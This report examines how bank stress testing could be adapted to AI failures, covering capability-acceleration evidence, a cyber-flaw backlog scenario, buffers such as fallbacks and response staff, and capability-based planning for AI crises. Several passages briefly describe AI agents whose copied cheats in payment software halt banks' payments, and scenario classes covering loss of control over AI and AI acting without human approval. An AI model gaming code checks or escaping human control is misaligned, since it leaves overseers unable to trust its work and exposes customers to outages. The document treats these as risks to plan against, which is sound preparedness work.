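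The AI Futures Project calculates that this puts the real speed-up from AI about five months ahead of its AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it likely that in 2027 AI will become so good at research that a company would rather rely on copies of it than on the best human team working without AI. In August, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

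Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. The published data also don't settle whether this is a jump or a faster trend. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a one-off jump with the Mythos models followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is a casual reading of a few points, but the distinction matters for a stress test because defenders can catch up after a one-off jump but may not if the pace itself has risen.

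Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Those three mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on vast numbers of problems. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in other areas. A computer can also easily check whether a model has broken into a simulated network, so progress in cyber abilities has probably sped up too.

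The sceptics point to ordinary work, where AI performs less well than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, AI's performance in real work is about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap is growing.

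This is a good reason to assume a slower labour channel, but it is less reassuring about attacks. An office worker's output has to be right nearly every time and fit into a messy organisation, while an attacker can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Both sides could therefore be right, with cyber abilities accelerating while most jobs change slowly.

The disagreement greatly affects the severe version. Below, the size of the jump and the head start stay the same, and only the pace afterwards changes.

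| Pace after the jump | Time to clear the backlog | Time exposed to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 4 months |
| 1.3 times normal | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 months |
| 3 times | Never | No end |

METR's range runs from the second row to the last. At three times the normal pace, the model finds 150 new flaws a month, exactly as many as the bank and its suppliers can fix, so the original backlog of 600 never shrinks. The pace matters more than the size of the jump, and a designer who chose the size carefully but left the pace at normal would have missed this.

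Defenders' capacity could rise too, because the same models can write and test repairs. If repairs sped up as much as discovery, the bank would clear its backlog faster than it would without the acceleration. An equal speedup seems plausible for writing repairs but less so for approving and installing them, which many banks do at fixed times with human sign-off. Banks could already measure how long these steps take.

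Acceleration also changes what counts as severe. At twice the old pace, the best models would be 12 months ahead of the old trend after one year, without any sudden jump. Someone who accepts METR's central estimate should use the severe version's capability level as the baseline for late 2027 and start the adverse scenario from there. The existing baseline still works for anyone who expects a return to the old trend.

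The bank's first decision, to repair the payment system before anything else, is the same in either case. The repairs take 26 days if new flaws appear at the normal pace and about a month if they appear three times as fast, both within the two-month head start. After that, keeping up with new flaws in the payment system would take at most a fifth of the bank's repair capacity. The dispute matters more for the next decision, which is whether to hire permanent staff for the other four fifths of the flaws or bring in contractors for half a year.

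## What a stress test result is for when there is no capital ratio

After running its capability-jump scenario, the imaginary bank still had to decide how many engineers to keep for software repairs. If the scenario had been a recession, its supervisor could have told it how much capital to hold, but no supervisor has a comparable rule for how many engineers a bank needs.

A bank stress test works because everyone accepts the CET1 capital ratio as the measure of damage, capital absorbs losses from any source, and a supervisor can act on the result. People planning for AI failures need substitutes for all three.

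### How a result becomes a requirement

Because of their results in the first US stress test, in 2009, 10 of the 19 largest banks had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months, and nine of them found private money (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Michael Barr worked at the Treasury then and now sits on the Federal Reserve's board.

From 2011 the Federal Reserve could also restrict a bank's dividends, either because its capital fell too far in the test or because its planning was poor. Banks complained that the second ground was subjective, and the Federal Reserve dropped it in 2020. Since then, a formula has turned each bank's result into a requirement:

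stress capital buffer = fall in the CET1 ratio under stress + one year's planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5%. Suppose the imaginary bank were American and planned to pay £1 billion in dividends, or 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Its ratio fell by 5 percentage points in the adverse scenario, from 15% to 10%, so adding the 1% for dividends would give a buffer of 6%. With the basic minimum of 4.5%, the bank would need a ratio of 10.5% in ordinary times. Below that, it would face limits on dividends and bonuses.

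The link is looser in Europe. The Bank of England considers its stress test results when it sets the countercyclical buffer, an extra requirement for all banks that it can raise in booms and cut in crises. UK supervisors also use the results to help set an unpublished buffer for each bank. The ECB uses the EU-wide test to set "guidance", the capital it expects a bank to hold above its legal requirements. A bank that falls below the guidance has to explain itself to the ECB, but it does not face automatic limits on dividends.

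Some tests, such as the ECB's 2026 reverse test, have no effect on capital. The Federal Reserve has also run separate scenarios, such as a recession with high inflation and the failure of large trading partners outside banking, to learn about risks without changing any bank's buffer. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in the Federal Reserve's main 2026 test, the banks' combined capital fell by the least since the 2020 reform, but that the Federal Reserve left their buffers unchanged while it revised the test.

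The rule the Federal Reserve dropped in 2020 may be the most useful model for AI failures, because it let a supervisor penalise bad planning without relying on a capital ratio. The banks' complaint about it would apply to AI too. A supervisor who wants to penalise a firm for poor preparation needs a measure the firm cannot dismiss as opinion.

### Hours and days instead of pounds

One possible substitute for the capital ratio is the number of hours customers lose an essential service. UK financial regulators already use a version of this measure. They require firms to identify their important services and set the longest tolerable disruption to each. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Each limit works like a hurdle rate, except that the firm sets it.

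Hours of disruption are harder to add up across services than financial losses. A bank can combine mortgage and trading losses because both are in pounds, but a day without wage payments does not do the same harm as a day without share dealing. Planners could convert both into money, but they would also have to guess the cost of a late wage. It seems better to set a separate limit for each service and accept that a firm may pass on one and fail on another.

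Other candidates are the time a firm needs to withdraw a faulty model and the time it needs to repair exposed software. The first has an advantage over the capital ratio because a firm can measure it in a drill. A bank has to estimate the effect of losing £5 billion on its loans with a model, which may be as outdated as the one used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But it can switch off its fraud-screening service one Sunday and time how long it takes to get payments moving without it. The drill will probably understate the time needed in a real failure, because the staff expect it and everything else is working.

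Repair time is only partly measurable. The imaginary bank can find out whether it fixes 150 flaws a month, but the figure of 600 flaws waiting for repair after a 12-month jump comes from the scenario, and no drill can check it.

### Which buffers work whatever the cause

To see whether any buffer against AI failures is as versatile as capital, consider the two payment failures described earlier. A faulty update to a shared screening service stopped six banks, and AI agents' copied cheats in payment software stopped four others. Suppose the banks could add one of these buffers:

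- A simple manual or rule-based fallback that carries 40% of payments.
- A second supplier that can take on two banks after a day.
- A rehearsed rollback that restores the old version in six hours instead of a day.
- Twice as many engineers to reconnect banks and check code.

| Buffer | Payments delayed by the faulty update | Payments delayed by the copied cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 million | 12 million |
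| Fallback | 9 million | 7.2 million |
| Second supplier | 11 million | 12 million |
| Rehearsed rollback | 10.5 million | 12 million |
| Twice the engineers | 12 million | 6 million |

The sizes of the buffers are invented, so the exact ranking means little. But a second supplier or a rollback would not help against the cheats, however large the buffer. Only the fallback and the engineers help in both cases, and the fallback does so only if the agents have never touched it.

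Extra engineers also help after a jump in capability. If the bank and its suppliers could fix 300 flaws a month instead of 150, they would clear the backlog from the severe version in 2.4 months instead of six. The period of exposure to attackers would fall from four months to about 12 days. A fallback would not shorten that period, but it would limit the damage from an attack that could not reach the fallback.

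Spare response staff are therefore the nearest thing to capital in these examples, but they are a poorer buffer. Capital can absorb any kind of loss, while an engineer who can reconnect a bank may not be able to check payment code. Several banks may also be counting on the same engineers. Supervisors do not let two banks count the same pound of capital, and they would need to apply the same rule to response staff.

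### Who could demand them

Financial regulators already expect firms to keep important services running, and they could add a penalty like the limit on dividends. For example, they could bar a bank that failed a drill from handing another important service to an AI model until the bank passed one.

Financial regulators have less power over suppliers than over the firms they supervise. The UK regime for critical third parties has so far covered four cloud providers, so it excludes companies that only develop models. Hospitals, power companies and water companies have their own regulators, and a flaw in a widely used model could affect all of them at once.

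Governments have begun to regulate the developers, but mainly by requiring them to report. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists duties to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2026, and under laws in California and New York. Each law assumes that whoever receives the report can find the source of the problem, contain it and repair the damage. Developers' own safety policies have a similar gap, because crossing a threshold triggers action only by the developer. Thresholds also differ between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

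### Planning for capabilities instead of likelihoods

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to start from the capabilities they would need, an approach defence planners have long used and call capability-based planning. The main alternative is the risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. Influenza topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual probability below 1 in 100,000. It could easily leave out an unprecedented AI failure on either ground, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of such a failure well.

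The researchers, mostly from a taskforce at the organisation Arcadia Impact, collected scenarios in four classes:

| Class | What varies between its scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | How concentrated access is, whether the harm is tangible, whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends it, whether they have legal authority, whether AI acts without human approval |
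| AI and biology | Intent, authority, concentration |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intent, concentration, human approval |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, so the team looked for a scenario to match each combination in each class. If several fitted, it chose the most severe. The library has 28 scenarios.

The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each a pairing of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, a rater first asks whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores its effectiveness, E, and its side effects, X, from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is

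(number of scenarios where it meets a need, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) / 28.

So far, the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A government generally could not improvise 12 of those 13 in time. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But when the rule counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, mobilisation dropped to about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), and containing a deployed model ranked first with about nine (32%).

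The team suggests that a government could act before settling its attitude to risk, because most rules give similar rankings. The evidence for this is weak, because there are so few ratings and all of them come from people who helped develop the method. Mobilising institutions is also defined so broadly that it would help in almost any crisis. The stricter rule is more informative, and it gives a different ranking.

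A more important result, if it holds up, is that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, while the biological ones required few. A government with half of those 12 capabilities might achieve nothing, whereas a bank with half the capital it needs can still absorb half the loss. Even if each capability had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

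The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues warn that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. If planners counted scenarios, a capability useful only against terrorists would score 80%, while one that helped in all the other disasters would score 20%. The count therefore acts as an unstated set of probabilities. Choosing scenarios by fixed questions makes this bias easier to see, but the team acknowledges that the bias remains and that a different team would have chosen different questions.

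### Choosing a plan for many futures

A government or a bank with a list of capabilities still has to decide which to buy first. One way to choose is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003. Analysts test each candidate plan in many modelled futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well across most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

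One common measure of a plan is its regret, the gap between its result and the best result available in the same future. In the payments example, the fallback is the best choice against the faulty update. Against the cheats, it delays 1.2 million more payments than extra engineers would, so its largest regret is 1.2 million. The largest regret is 3 million for the engineers and 6 million for each of the other two plans. If all four plans cost the same, the fallback is the most robust choice by this measure. A bank that wanted the fewest delays on average would prefer the engineers only if it thought copied cheats would cause more than 71% of such failures.

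The next step is to find what would make the fallback a bad choice. If it could carry less than a third of payments instead of 40%, the engineers would be the option with the smaller regret. The bank can run a drill to measure how much the fallback can carry.

A severe-but-plausible test based only on the faulty update would have ranked the rollback above the extra engineers, and the bank would not have learned that the rollback was useless against the cheats. But that test would better show how large a buffer the bank needs, because it sets a level of severity and a limit. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their ratings cannot be used to decide how to divide resources or when to start spending.

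The three methods therefore work best together. A government could use the capability list to find what it lacks, compare the candidates across many futures, and use a stress test to decide how much to buy. Somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, because under the regret rule one terrible but almost impossible future can determine the choice.

### What banks do when they know the test

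When a stress test result determines a bank's capital requirement, the bank has a reason to tailor its preparation to the test. Barr recalls that in the late 2010s some American banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term, and renewing them as a real recession began would have been prohibitively expensive. The banks had improved their results without becoming much safer, and supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

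In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve to get a say in its stress test models and scenarios. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish the models and let the public comment on them. Barr was the only board member to vote against it.

Barr's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) lists gaming as one of ten objections. Banks would buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and many might buy the same ones. In their comments, they would criticize whatever raised their requirements and ignore whatever was too lenient. Yearly consultations would slow changes to the models. Banks would also invest less in their own risk management, which could lead to a "model monoculture".

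Barr said the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have left projected capital about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from changing the models, not from publishing them, and the Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of it. Barr doubted that the offset would last. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that gaming of the test would increase but did not estimate its cost.

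The first argument for publication is fairness. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve Board's vice chair for supervision, argues that banks had no meaningful way to appeal against results that varied unreasonably from year to year (Bowman, 2025). She also expects public feedback to make the models more reliable, and banks to plan their capital better once they understand their requirements. Waller (2025), another board member, says that because the results help to set legal requirements, firms should be able to see how the Federal Reserve calculates them. This is a strong argument for publishing the details of any test that imposes costs on a particular company.

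The evidence that publishing a test improves it is weaker. OFHEO's model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was public, yet it stayed out of date for years. The Federal Reserve received only five comments on its 2026 scenarios and barely changed them, so that case doesn't support the idea that publication brings useful criticism or that it lets banks weaken the test.

The delay that Barr predicted has happened at least once, when the board decided in February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), Bowman wanted to correct any faults that the public found in the models before calculating new buffers. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, replied that the old buffers were outdated and that the delay was the stagnation he had expected.

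The board approved the final rules six to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and major changes to the models. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects yearly swings in requirements to shrink by about half without a material change in overall capital, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report.

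Arithmetic alone could produce that reduction, because a two-year average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one it replaces. But averaging also delays the response to a new danger. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly changing loan book, but for AI it could mean averaging a test from before a capability jump with one from after it.

Barr would prefer to separate stress tests from capital requirements. Regulation would set fixed buffers, leaving supervisors free to vary their scenarios and keep the details confidential. Barr admits that the buffers would fit each bank's risks less closely. Banking Dive reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, called the approach poor policy. AI tests involve a similar trade-off, because a test with no consequences can explore unusual dangers but is easy to ignore.

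Direct drills would make the choice less stark. A macro hedge improves a modelled result without preventing the loss. If supervisors instead switch off a supplier's model and time how long payments stop, the simplest way to pass may be to build a fallback that works. Supervisors could therefore publish the time limit and how they will measure the stoppage, which would meet much of the demand for fairness. They could keep secret which service they will switch off and when, so that banks can't bring in extra engineers for that week or neglect all the other services.
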